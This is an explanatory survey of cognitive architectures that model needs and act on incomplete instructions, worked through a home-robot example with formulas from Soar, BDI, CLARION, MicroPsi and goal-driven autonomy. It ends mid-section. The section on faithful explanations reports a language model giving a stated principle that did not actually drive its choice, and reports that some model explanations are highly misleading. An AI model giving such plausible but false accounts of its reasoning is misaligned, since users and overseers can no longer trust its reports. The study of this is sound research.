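# Explaining and extending cognitive architectures that model needs and act on incomplete specifications

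## What is a cognitive architecture, and what does it mean to explain or extend one?

A cognitive architecture is the fixed part of an artificial agent: its memories, how they represent information, and the processes that operate on that information. The agent's knowledge of a particular job is separate and can change. Psychologists and AI researchers have built cognitive architectures since the 1970s, some to model how people think and others to control robots, game characters and simulated pilots. Some architectures choose actions by representing needs, either the agent's own or those of the person it works for. They often have to act on instructions that leave out a lot. A person who lives with such an agent will want to know why it did something, and a developer will want to add to it without breaking what already works.

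### Fixed architecture, changeable knowledge

*Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) defines a cognitive architecture as whatever stays constant in an agent over time and across tasks. The agent's beliefs are not part of the architecture, because they change. The architecture is like a computer that runs many programs, or a building whose foundation, roof and rooms stay put while the furniture moves.

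The designer decides what belongs to the architecture and what is knowledge added to it. One architecture may contain a planner, while another plans with knowledge that a developer wrote. Langley and colleagues point out that this choice affects what the agent can learn from experience and what its designers can optimise from the start. The choice also matters for needs, since a need for energy could be part of the architecture or part of the added knowledge.

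The running example is a home robot with two needs of its own, energy and social contact. It can drive around, pick things up, talk, and dock at a charger. It lives with one person, who told it on the first day to keep the living room tidy and has told it very little since.

### One decision in Soar

Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Researchers mostly use ACT-R to model human behaviour. Soar dates from the early 1980s, and *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how it works today.

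The agent's picture of the present moment sits in *working memory*: what it perceives, what it has inferred, what its goals are. Its know-how takes the form of if-then rules, and a rule fires when its conditions match working memory. In many rule-based systems each cycle picks one rule and fires it, so the rules are the options. In Soar all matching rules fire in parallel, and the options are *operators*, which are possible actions or steps of reasoning. Rules propose operators, compare them and carry them out. For the home robot, one pass through the cycle might go like this:

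1. **Input.** Perception adds new facts to working memory: a cup on the living-room floor, the person in the armchair with a book, the battery at 45%.
2. **Elaboration.** Matching rules fire in waves until nothing new fires. One rule infers that the cup is out of place. Others propose three operators: fetch the cup, start a conversation, drive to the charger. Further rules add preferences. They reject conversation while the person is reading, and they rank fetching above charging while the battery is over 20%.
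3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects "fetch the cup".
4. **Application.** Rules that match the selected operator carry it out, for instance by writing a motor command into working memory.
5. **Output.** The command goes to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

The five steps and the selection procedure are part of the architecture, while the rules about cups, books and batteries are knowledge, which a developer could replace entirely with rules about flying aircraft. According to the official Soar manual, the architecture cannot solve any problem without added knowledge.

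Here the robot gets stuck at step 4. "Fetch" is too abstract for any single rule to turn into a motor command, so the same operator stays selected and the robot does nothing. Soar treats this as an *impasse* and creates a *substate*, a separate workspace for finding the missing knowledge. Its developers have also called this a subgoal. The same cycle runs inside it with smaller operators. In Laird's example of a room-cleaning robot, the operators for "fetch" include remembering the current location, finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Some of those are abstract too and lead to substates of their own, until the robot reaches operators that directly move its wheels and gripper.

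An impasse also arises when no rule proposes an operator, or when rules propose several and the preferences do not determine which to choose. Suppose the developer never wrote the rule that compares fetching with charging. The two operators tie, and in the substate the robot can simulate each one, search its memories or ask the person. Once the substate produces an answer, Soar deletes the substate and usually compiles the reasoning into a new rule, a form of learning called *chunking*. The next time a matching situation comes up, the rule fires without deliberation. An impasse can also end because the situation changes. If the person picks up the cup, the proposal to fetch it disappears and the tie ends.

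Nothing in this cycle gives the agent a need. Laird notes that Soar has no built-in intrinsic reward, although an experimental version derived one from appraisal theory, a psychological account of how emotions arise. In standard Soar, then, somebody would have to write rules for the robot's need for company.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Developers program another family of agents, BDI agents, in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, following the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 account of practical reasoning. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) argues for each part with the case of air-traffic control. The system needs beliefs because no single act of sensing reveals the whole wind field, and desires because it has several objectives, which may clash. It also needs intentions, which are commitments that stand until certain conditions end them. A system that reconsiders everything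 whenever the wind shifts may spend its time calculating while the aircraft keep flying, but one that never reconsiders may follow a plan that no longer works. In the system the paper describes, then on trial at Sydney airport, the scheduling agent kept a landing sequence until all the aircraft had landed or until it judged that the next one could not make its slot. A BDI agent's know-how is stored in plan-rules. According to *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020), a survey, a plan-rule typically names a triggering event, the beliefs that must hold for the plan to apply, and the steps to take. The interpreter that selects and runs the plans is the fixed part.

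### Whose needs?

"Modelling human needs" can mean giving the agent human-like needs of its own, such as the home robot's needs for energy and social contact. Unlike a goal, a need is never finished. The goal of fetching the cup ends once the cup is in the kitchen, but a full battery starts to drain at once. The nearest thing in ordinary BDI programming is a *maintenance goal*, a goal to keep some condition true. In an example from de Silva and colleagues, the goal becomes active when a battery's charge falls below 20%. Such a goal is either active or inactive. Architectures built around needs usually add a *drive*, the current strength with which an unmet need pushes the agent to act, which can grow gradually.

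The same phrase can also mean representing the needs of the person the agent serves. A robot can be wrong about these much more easily than about its own battery. The kitchen robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) has variables for the user, for objects and for itself. It can also store the order in which each user expects actions to happen. If one person ordered the kitchen cleaned and a second person does not know about it, the robot's trip to the kitchen will surprise only the second. The robot therefore has some information about each user, but modelling what users expect falls well short of modelling their needs.

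The robot's needs and the person's needs can conflict. If the robot has had no company all day and the person wants a quiet evening, a robot that represents only its own needs starts talking, one that represents only the person's needs stays silent, and one that represents both has to weigh them. The difference also affects explanations. "I came over because of a need for company" doesn't specify whose need it was, and the person would probably react quite differently depending on the answer.

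### What the instructions leave out

An incomplete specification leaves out information about the agent's goals, its world or the wishes of the person it serves. The robot encounters all three kinds of gap in its first week.

- **Goals.** "Keep the living room tidy" does not settle whether a half-finished jigsaw on the floor counts as mess.
- **World model.** The person has moved the charger behind the sofa, and the robot's map still shows it in the hall.
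- **The person's wishes.** The person has never said whether the robot may speak to them while they are on the phone.

The jigsaw and the phone call are different cases, though they are easy to confuse. The jigsaw is a gap in a task that the person did give. A better definition of "tidy" would close that gap, but no definition of "tidy" would cover phone calls.

Soar's impasses reveal some of these gaps. If no rule ranks two options, the tie causes an impasse, which shows that knowledge is missing. But this mechanism cannot detect a rule that applies more broadly than the developer intended. Suppose the developer wrote a rule that anything on the floor other than furniture is out of place. The rule matches the jigsaw, so the robot selects "put away" without an impasse and undoes an afternoon's work by putting the jigsaw back in its box.

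### Interpretable, explainable, faithful

Now suppose that the robot breaks off a conversation and drives to its charger, and the person asks why.

An architecture is *interpretable* if a person with suitable knowledge can follow how it works directly. Soar is mostly interpretable because a programmer can read the rules and see which ones fired. However, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes a "wall" between an agent's knowledge and the numbers the architecture keeps about that knowledge, such as how recently and how often the agent has used a memory. These numbers affect what the agent retrieves and chooses, but its rules cannot read them. For example, the robot might drive to the hall because the hall came up more recently in memory than the sofa, and have no direct way to find out why it chose the hall.

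An architecture is *explainable* if it can give extra information from which a person can understand why it acted. Readable rules don't guarantee this, because an ordinary user is unlikely to read them. They aren't necessary either, since a separate program can explain the behaviour of a neural network whose workings nobody can follow directly. BDI agents are easier to explain because they store beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data structures. Rao and Georgeff chose this design partly because it helps when the system has to communicate with people.

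A *faithful* explanation names what actually caused the decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. On this view, faithfulness comes in degrees and can be tested. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes checking an explanatory claim by editing the agent's situation and running the decision again. If $\pi$ is the decision-maker and $s'$ is the edited situation, the claim "in $s'$ it would choose $a$" is true exactly when $a = \pi(s')$. For example, if a robot's explanation for driving off is that its battery was low, the decision can be rerun with a full battery and everything else unchanged. If the robot still drives off, the low battery was not the cause, or at least not the only one. Each test covers only one edit,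 and an edit that describes an impossible situation gives no evidence for or against the explanation.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes explanations that predict the same outputs as a system from those that describe the same mechanism. Predicting the outputs is the weaker standard. For example, the rule "it leaves when the battery drops below 20%" might fit every departure anyone has observed, even if the robot actually leaves because its drive for energy has overtaken its drive for company. The rule will fail on a day when the drive for company is unusually strong.

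A complete log of the robot's decision would list every fact in working memory and every rule that fired. It would be as faithful as anyone could ask, and hopeless as an answer to the person in the armchair. Wang and colleagues have some evidence on milder cases. They gave 33 volunteers from academic institutions written scenarios in which a kitchen robot does something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher before it has collected any cups. (It cannot open the door while holding things.) The volunteers rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

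| What the explanation contained | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal alone | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

People did not rate more complete explanations as more useful, though they rated the long lists far higher than a bare goal. These lists were also much shorter than a real log. The ratings came from a questionnaire about what people thought would help them, completed without a robot present.

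An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by reading well but being false. The robot would be giving such an explanation if it said "I thought you might like some quiet" when it was leaving to recharge. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a real case in GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI language model. They gave it a dilemma in which driving straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to drive on and explained that when the numbers are equal, it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which shows that this principle was not what decided its answer.

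Their broader test asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They compare the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

A gain of 100% means that the explanation removes all of the observer's errors, and a gain of 0% means that it doesn't help. Across 18 language models the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative. But 5–15% of them were highly misleading, meaning that all five observer models predicted wrongly after reading them. A model's explanations can therefore be informative on average and still be badly wrong in the case a user asks about.

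### Extensible

An architecture is *extensible* if developers can add new needs, goals, skills or components without rebuilding the rest or making it behave worse. Adding knowledge is the easier kind of extension. Rao and Georgeff report that developers can add plans to their BDI systems without modifying the existing ones. In one air-combat simulator, replacing FORTRAN rules with plans cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day. This is a single application, reported by the approach's own developers, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

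Changing the architecture itself takes longer. Soar began with rules as its only long-term memory, and over the decades its developers added reinforcement learning, a memory for facts, a memory for past episodes and a system for spatial reasoning. After about 40 years of work, Laird rates Soar's handling of emotion as only partial and writes that essential elements still seem to be missing.

One half of the definition can also hold without the other. If the home robot gains a third need, such as curiosity, its rules for energy and social contact may stay exactly the same. But because the robot has only one body, on some evenings it will now explore the hall at the hour when it used to charge.

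## How does an architecture turn needs into goals and actions?

A robot with several needs but one body can pursue only one goal at a time, so its architecture must include a way to choose one. CLARION, a cognitive architecture that Ron Sun and colleagues built to simulate human psychology, chooses goals using a few formulas simple enough to work through by hand. *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control* (Gomez and Sun, 2024) uses them to model people who have to ignore distractions or choose between fruit and chocolate. Nothing in the formulas is specific to people, so the home robot can use them too.

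### From drives to a goal in CLARION

CLARION has four subsystems. The motivational subsystem handles drives and goals, the action-centred subsystem picks the next action, the metacognitive subsystem regulates those two, and a fourth stores general knowledge. Each has an upper level of explicit knowledge, such as rules, and a lower level of implicit knowledge, mostly in neural networks. Drives are in the lower level and goals are in the upper. According to *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, a set of lecture slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun, many drives are active at once and their focus is diffuse, while the agent pursues a single, more specific goal.

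Suppose it is evening, the robot's battery is low, and the person has just put down their book. CLARION first computes the strength of each drive $d$:

$$\text{drive strength}_d = \text{stimulus level}_d \times \text{deficit}_d$$

The stimulus level is how relevant the current situation is to the drive. The deficit is the agent's internal tendency towards that drive, which for energy can be the missing charge. With made-up numbers for stimulus and deficit, the energy drive is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the drive for contact is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The robot's deficit is larger for energy than for contact, but the person is nearby and free to talk, so the drive for contact is stronger.

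Next, CLARION scores each goal $g$ by how well it would serve the drives:

$$\text{goal strength}_g = \sum_d \text{relevance}_{d \to g} \times \text{drive strength}_d$$

The robot could have three goals. "Recharge" serves only its need for energy, "approach the user" serves only its need for contact, and "ask the user to plug me in" partly serves both.

| Goal | Relevance to energy | Relevance to contact | Strength | Probability |
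|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Approach the user | 0 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ask the user to plug me in | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.564 | 0.50 |

The last column is there because CLARION doesn't simply take the strongest goal. It picks one at random from a Boltzmann distribution, which gives stronger goals a higher probability:

$$p(g) = \frac{e^{\text{strength}_g/\tau}}{\sum_h e^{\text{strength}_h/\tau}}$$

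The sum runs over all the goals $h$. The parameter $\tau$, the *temperature*, controls how random the choice is and is set to 0.1 in the table. At a temperature of 0.01, the robot would ask to be plugged in 92% of the time and would almost never drive to the charger. At a temperature of 1, the three probabilities would be 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, and the needs would hardly matter. Even with all the numbers fixed, the robot can act differently in identical situations, so a full answer to "why did you come over?" would have to mention chance.

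Wilson and colleagues describe two other ways to set the goal. In the one they prefer, each drive votes for several goals and the goal with the highest score wins. Here the robot would ask to be plugged in, which scores 0.564. In the other, the agent adopts whichever goal best serves its strongest drive. That drive is contact, so the robot would approach the user, and the battery would not affect the choice. Only the first method can find compromises between drives.

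The voting method also gives the current goal a bonus, to stop the agent from switching back and forth between goals. If the robot is already approaching the user, a bonus of 0.05 raises that goal to 0.59, so the robot keeps approaching. Without the bonus, it would switch goals before reaching the user.

Multiplying stimulus by deficit has an awkward consequence. If nothing in the room has anything to do with charging, the stimulus level is zero and so is the energy drive, even with the battery at 5%. Wilson and colleagues avoid this for hunger with a different formula:

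$$\text{hunger} = 0.95 \times \max(0.30 \times \text{deficit},\ \text{stimulus} \times \text{deficit})$$

With a deficit of 0.95 and no food in sight, hunger is still 0.27, which is enough to start a search. A robot would similarly need enough drive to search for a charger hidden behind the sofa.

### From the goal to an action

Once the robot has a goal, the two levels of the action-centred subsystem each propose an action. The upper level has rules of the form "in this state, with this goal, do this". If several rules apply, it picks one at random, with equal weights by default. In the lower level, a neural network, often trained by trial and error, estimates how desirable each action is, and the level draws one from a Boltzmann distribution based on those estimates. If the goal is to get plugged in, a rule might propose driving to the armchair and asking, while the network might favour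 beeping next to the charger because that has worked before.

Which proposal wins depends on a setting called the *explicitness level*, from 0 (all network) to 1 (all rules). The metacognitive subsystem chooses it with another Boltzmann draw, this time over utilities:

$$\text{utility} = \text{explicitness} \times (\alpha \times \text{value}(g) - c)$$

Here $\text{value}(g)$ is the sum of the drive strengths, each multiplied by how well reaching the goal would satisfy that drive. The constant $\alpha$ scales the benefit, and $c$ is the penalty for explicit thought. In one of their simulations, Gomez and Sun set $\alpha$ to 1, $c$ to 0.16 and the temperature to 0.8. If reaching the robot's goal would satisfy each drive to degree 0.6, the goal's value is 0.564, and with 0 and 1 as the only options, the robot follows its rules about 62% of the time. If the drives weaken until the value is 0.16,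 the odds are even, and below that the robot mostly acts on habit. Needs therefore influence how carefully the robot thinks as well as which goals it pursues.

Gomez and Sun use this to explain why self-control seems to wear out. In Brandon Schmeichel's 2007 psychology experiment, one group had to ignore words on screen during a video, while another watched freely. The group that ignored the words then averaged 32.9 and 34.9 on two memory tests, compared with 34.7 and 38.3 for the other group. In the simulation, the effort of ignoring the words partly satisfies the drive for achievement, so the drive's deficit shrinks, which lowers the utility of explicit thought and reduces memory scores. The simulated group that ignored the words averaged 31.8 and 33.5, compared with 35.1 and 38.0 for the other. Gomez and Sun report that none of these differences, human or simulated, was statistically significant.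 They also set the deficit to shrink faster in the group that ignored the words (a rate of 0.54 against 0.36), so the direction of the simulated result follows from their assumptions.

Their other simulation matches its human data more closely. It reproduces an experiment in which people chose between fruit and chocolate while remembering either one digit or eight. With one digit, choices followed people's stated preferences, with a correlation of 0.60 in both the humans and the simulation. With eight, they followed implicit preferences, measured by reaction times, with a correlation of 0.45 in both. But Gomez and Sun set the explicitness levels by hand, so the drives did not produce the difference between the groups. Neither simulation tests how CLARION chooses between competing goals. In the memory simulation, for example, the only stated goal is taking part in the experiment. The part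 of CLARION that matters most for the home robot is precisely specified, but these results give little reason to think that it describes people.

### Urges in MicroPsi

MicroPsi, an architecture by the AI researcher Joscha Bach, is based on the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's PSI theory. *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013) presents the theory as a computational account, built on five basic human needs, of how cognition, motivation and emotion interact.

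*Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* (Bach, 2012) gives each need several parameters. For the robot's need for contact, the *target value* is how much company it tries to have, and the *deviation* from that target is the urge. The *weight* is how much this urge counts compared with equally large urges of other kinds. *Decay* is how fast the urge grows if nothing happens. *Gain* is how much satisfaction a friendly word brings, and *loss* is the penalty for a rebuff.

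Goals come from learning. MicroPsi generates a pleasure signal when a need moves towards its target and a displeasure signal when it moves away. These signals link the urge to the situations that satisfied or frustrated it. If sitting by the armchair has led to conversation before, being by the armchair becomes a goal the next time the urge for contact rises. CLARION's relevance numbers could be learned in a similar way, since Wilson and colleagues define relevance as how well a goal has served a drive in the past.

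Bach uses the parameters to model personality. High decay on the need for company produces an extravert, who has to keep seeking people out. An agreeable agent also has high decay, but it suffers large losses from negative social signals, so it tends to avoid arguments. A neurotic agent has higher loss and decay of competence and certainty, so it needs constant reassurance and overreacts to failure. This is a simple way to get different characters from one design, but at that point Bach had tried it only in simple multi-agent simulations and was still planning the comparison with human subjects.

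A later version of MicroPsi separates the strength of an urge from its *urgency*. Let $v$ be how well satisfied a need is, from 0 to 1, and $w$ its weight. Let $r$ be the time left to act and $k$ the period over which time pressure builds up. As long as $r$ is no greater than $k$:

$$\text{urge} = w(1 - v)^2 \qquad \text{urgency} = w\left(\frac{k - r}{k}\right)^2$$

Suppose both weights are 1 and $k$ is 60 minutes. The robot's need for energy is 40% satisfied, so its urge is 0.36, but the charger will be there all night, so its urgency is zero. The need for contact is 70% satisfied, so its urge is 0.09, but the person is going to bed in six minutes, so its urgency is 0.81. A sensible robot would talk now and charge later. CLARION's basic formula has no separate term for time, so a designer would have to include the approaching bedtime in the stimulus level.

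### Feelings, vectors and vetoes

LIDA, another cognitive architecture, builds motivation from feelings, which in its terminology include emotions. *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) places these feelings inside the cycle that LIDA continually repeats as it perceives and acts. The paper describes mechanisms of increasing complexity over a range of time scales, including alarms, appraisals of the situation, attraction and aversion, and deliberate planning. In the home robot, an alarm might stop the wheels at the top of the stairs, while planning could schedule the whole evening around recharging. CLARION, in contrast, applies the same calculation to every drive.

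Standard reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a single reward. *Neural Networks With Motivation* (2021) gives part of the reason for modelling several needs instead. In ordinary goal-conditioned learning, the agent works towards one fixed goal, whereas an agent with motivation has several goals at once, which keep changing, and has to decide which to pursue.

Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, keep the needs apart as a vector $y$, which lists how dissatisfied each need currently is. Another vector, $x$, lists the agent's long-term priorities. The reward for moving from one moment to the next is the drop in dissatisfaction, weighted by priority:

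$$r_{t+1} = x \cdot (y_t - y_{t+1})$$

Suppose an hour on the charger lowers the robot's dissatisfaction with energy from 0.8 to 0.3 but raises its dissatisfaction with contact from 0.6 to 0.7. With priorities of 1 for energy and 0.5 for contact, the reward is 0.45. With priorities of 0.1 and 1, the reward is −0.05, so the same hour counts as a small punishment. The learning signal is still a single number, but the vector shows how each need contributed to it and makes it possible to change the agent's priorities without redefining its needs.

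Kolonin and Krykov tried this on an agent that plays ping-pong against a wall. It had four needs: to receive positive feedback, to avoid negative feedback, to meet novel states and to have its expectations confirmed. They varied the priorities of the two feedback needs. When positive feedback had priority, the agent learned to play in every condition. When the two were equal, it learned more slowly, and in some set-ups it never learned, because the penalties for missing discouraged it from trying new strategies. For the home robot, this suggests that a strong aversion to rebuffs could stop it from ever learning when the person likes to talk. However, the experiment didn't compare the vector with an ordinary single reward. It also varied only the priorities of reward and punishment, which is very different from balancing energy against company.

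Adding up benefits, as CLARION does, has another drawback: a large benefit can outweigh a serious objection. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, propose a scoring rule for actions that is meant to give objections something like a veto:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \Big(\prod_j C_{ij}\Big)^{1/p_i} \prod_k (1 - D_{ik})$$

For each goal $i$ with weight $w_i$, the rule takes the geometric mean of the $p_i$ considerations $C$ in favour of the action, then multiplies by one minus each discouragement $D$. A discouragement of 1 reduces that goal's contribution to zero. But the rule then adds up the contributions of all the goals, so if the objection to interrupting a phone call counts only under the goal of legitimacy, affiliation still adds points and the robot may interrupt anyway. To veto the action, the designer would have to enter the objection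 under every goal. Mikeda and Goertzel present their architecture as a design, without a full implementation, so nobody has yet seen how the rule behaves in practice.

### Who chooses the needs?

All these formulas take a list of needs as given, and the lists differ a lot.

| Design | Needs | Origin of the list |
|---|---|---|
| CLARION (Wilson and colleagues) | Food, water, sleep, safety and reproduction, plus eleven mostly social drives such as affiliation, power, fairness and curiosity | Lists by earlier psychologists, including Murray, Maslow and Reiss |
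| MicroPsi (Bach) | Food, water and freedom from injury; affiliation and internal legitimacy (living up to one's own norms); competence, certainty and aesthetics | Dörner's PSI theory |
| Conversational agent (Mikeda and Goertzel) | Competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing, aesthetic coherence | The PSI tradition, without the bodily needs |
| Ping-pong agent (Kolonin and Krykov) | Positive feedback, avoiding negative feedback, novelty, predictability | Chosen for the experiment |

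Bach writes that MicroPsi's list of social needs is "obviously" incomplete. Wilson and colleagues defend CLARION's list of drives by claiming that, according to empirical data, the drives are largely uncorrelated. If that is right, the list doesn't include the same need under two names, though it could still have gaps.

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, doubt that data of this kind can settle the matter. Researchers can show statistically that two questionnaires measure different things without learning how the underlying needs differ. Their more fundamental criticism is that psychologists use such needs to explain behaviour without explaining the needs themselves. For example, saying that people explore because they have a need for competence doesn't explain what that need is or how it produces exploration.

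As an alternative, Murayama and Jach describe an agent that treats information as rewarding. When it notices a gap in its knowledge, it estimates how valuable the missing information would be and searches for it if the value is high enough. Success makes similar information more attractive, and the new knowledge exposes further gaps, so the agent keeps searching. No part of the model represents a need for competence, though an observer would say the agent has one. Murayama and Jach concede that broad needs are useful for prediction, and that their model still assumes something like a motive to seek rewarding information.

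Sheldon and Ryan (2025), in *Beyond reductionism*, reply that such a computational approach can't explain what energises human behaviour without higher-order constructs. Ryan co-founded the theory that popularised the need for competence, so the disagreement is about the foundations of the field and looks unlikely to end soon.

Part of this dispute can be settled for a robot. If a developer writes a drive for contact into the software, that drive is one of the causes of what the robot does, and anyone can check this by setting it to zero. Whether two needs are distinct is still an open question, and the answer affects how the robot behaves. If a developer splits the robot's need for contact into "affiliation" and "recognition", and gives each the old drive strength of 0.54 and the old relevance numbers, the same need is counted twice and the strength of "approach the user" doubles to 1.08.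 At the same temperature as before, the probability of "approach the user" rises from 0.40 to 0.87, while the probability of "recharge" falls from 0.10 to about 0.001.

Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014) object to building social needs into the agent at all. In *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, they complain that MicroPsi's physiological, cognitive and social needs "are all hard-wired". Their own architecture, ARS, takes its overall structure from Freud and derives every motive from the body. It represents a bodily tension, such as an empty stomach, as a number between 0 and 1. The agent uses that number to value its memories of whatever relieved the tension before. Social rules then adjust these values before the agent checks which options are realistic and chooses a goal.

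This moves the hard-wiring without removing it, because Schaat and colleagues still have to specify which bodily tensions exist. They take these from Freud, including four kinds of sexual drive. Under this approach, a robot whose only bodily need is electricity could learn to seek out the person who plugs it in, but it would have no reason to seek company if it could always reach its charger. A designer who wants a sociable robot therefore has a good reason to make social contact a need in its own right. Mikeda and Goertzel's design shows that designers can choose needs fairly freely, since it replaces the bodily needs of the PSI tradition but keeps much of the machinery. Evidence that the machinery works would therefore be only weak support for any particular list of needs.

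### Where do new goals come from?

Even with the right needs, the robot in the worked example can only choose among three goals that somebody wrote down. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly regards this as a general weakness of such models. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), he asks how to specify an agent's internal goals precisely enough to compute with them, and how a motivational system can be flexible enough to handle new situations. Many models assume a small, fixed set of goals, whereas people keep inventing new ones.

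O'Reilly's partial answer is that the brain considers one candidate plan at a time. Different brain areas represent the outcome, the plan and the overall balance of benefit and cost, and they influence one another until they settle on a combination that fits. Considering plans singly lets the brain use the same machinery to judge the distance or effort of each one, including plans the agent has never tried. O'Reilly and colleagues built a simulated rat that works this way and forages in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables in four different places. On each run, the rat is short of two things and has to choose its target sensibly, but only from the four its designers provided.

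According to O'Reilly, people also value things differently once they have committed to a goal. They choose a goal cautiously, but then focus narrowly on it and find it unpleasant to give up. This difference may be why people put off tasks that turn out not to be so bad once they start. CLARION's bonus for the current goal captures a little of this. A fuller model would need separate ways of valuing goals before and after commitment, and some equivalent of frustration when progress stalls.

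*A Perspective on Lifelong Open-Ended Learning Autonomy for Robotics through Cognitive Architectures* (2023) ranks motivational systems by how far they go beyond their designer's goals. At level 0, the robot has one goal from its designer. At level 1, it chooses among several such goals, and at level 2 it also generates its own subgoals. At level 3, nobody knows the robot's goals in advance. The three-goal example is at level 1. CLARION itself can go further, since *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* (2009), also by Sun, hypothesises that agents can generate goals on the fly from their drives and acquire new drives beyond the built-in ones.

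A goal can also become independent of the need it came from. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks for a fancy restaurant without being hungry. The goal is obviously connected to eating and company, but it can direct behaviour by itself. CLARION's goal formula can't represent this directly, because a goal's strength depends entirely on current drives.

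The robot's oldest instruction, to keep the living room tidy, has this problem. Tidying serves neither energy nor contact, so its relevance to both is zero and so is its strength. If tidying were added to the three goals above, the robot would choose it about once in 560 draws, and only because the Boltzmann formula never gives any goal a probability of exactly zero. In CLARION, a designer can make tidiness relevant to a social drive on the architecture's list, such as deference, or use the instruction to create a new derived drive. Either way, someone has to decide how strongly the instruction should compete with the need to recharge, because the person who gave it didn't specify this.

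## How does an agent decide when its goals, its world or the person's wishes are not fully specified?

So far the home robot has chosen among three goals that somebody wrote down. On its third evening it drives to the hall to recharge, but the person has moved the charger behind the sofa. Nobody gave the robot the goal of finding a missing charger. Later that evening it comes across the half-finished jigsaw. It has a goal that may apply, "keep the living room tidy", but it doesn't know what the person meant by it.

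Researchers have mostly studied these two situations separately. Goal reasoning is the study of how an agent can adopt, change and drop goals when something unexpected happens. Other researchers assume that a person wants something definite and that the agent has to estimate what it is.

### When looking up a goal is not enough

According to *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), an agent needs goal reasoning when its designer cannot write a complete function from situations to goals, $F: S \to G$, that gives the right goal for everything the agent could encounter. With such a function, the agent would only have to look up its goals. Goal reasoning is most useful when the human operator is sometimes out of reach, since an operator who was always there could simply steer the agent. The home robot easily meets the first condition, and it meets the second whenever the person is asleep or on the phone.

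Michael Cox, another researcher in the field, describes the agent's task with a goal transformation function:

$$\beta(s, g) \to g'$$

The function $\beta$ takes the current state $s$ and the current goal $g$ and returns a goal $g'$, which may be the same as $g$. If $s$ is an empty hall and $g$ is "recharge", $g'$ might be "find the charger". If $\beta$ always returns the goal it received, the agent is an ordinary planner. Cox also defines a set of smaller operations $\delta$, such as deleting a goal or replacing it with a subgoal, which an agent can chain together as $g' = \delta_n(\ldots\delta_2(\delta_1(g)))$. This notation can describe bad choices of goal as well as good ones, so a designer still needs a procedure for computing $\beta$.

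### Four steps in an underwater vehicle

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the best-known procedure, *goal-driven autonomy*. The planner produces a plan and, for each action, an expectation of the state that should follow. While carrying out the plan, the agent repeats four steps.

Aha's group tried this on a small underwater vehicle. Such vehicles can be out of contact with their operators for weeks, and their sonar gives them a poor picture of their surroundings. The vehicle's three goals were to go to a starting point, survey a region as if looking for mines, and return to where it was launched. The researchers then simulated a surface vessel passing through, making engine noise. In some trials the vessel also sent out sonar pings, which meant it was hunting the vehicle.

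1. **Detect a discrepancy.** The vehicle compares what it observes with what it expected. Numbers such as depth have to be off by more than a set tolerance. Here it expected no engine noise and hears some.
2. **Explain it.** The vehicle searches for an event that would account for the noise. Noise alone suggests that a vessel is in range. Noise with pings suggests a hostile vessel.
3. **Formulate a goal.** Rules examine the current state and may produce a new goal with a priority. A harmless vessel produces none, while a hostile one produces "retreat to the safe point" with a high priority.
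4. **Manage the goals.** The vehicle ranks its goals and plans for the top one, so retreating displaces the survey. When the pings stop, it concludes that the hostile vessel has gone and goes back to surveying.

The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in Chesapeake Bay. These tests show that the whole loop runs on a single-core processor in real water. They don't show much about how well the vehicle would handle a surprise its developers hadn't thought of, because the developers wrote the rule for retreating and then checked that the vehicle retreated. The water was calm, and there was no other agent to compare it with. (Other researchers have had agents learn such rules from experts.)

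The home robot can go through the same steps when it expects a charger in the hall and sees none. Somebody may have moved the charger, or the robot's camera may be faulty. The first explanation leads to the goal of searching the house and the second to testing the camera, so a wrong explanation will waste some of the remaining battery. For the fourth step, a robot with drives could use CLARION's formula to score the new goal along with its old goals.

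### What happens to a goal that has to wait

Goal-driven autonomy does not cover postponed goals or their constraints. Aha's group therefore developed the *goal lifecycle*, in which the agent stores each goal with its constraints and moves it through a series of stages.

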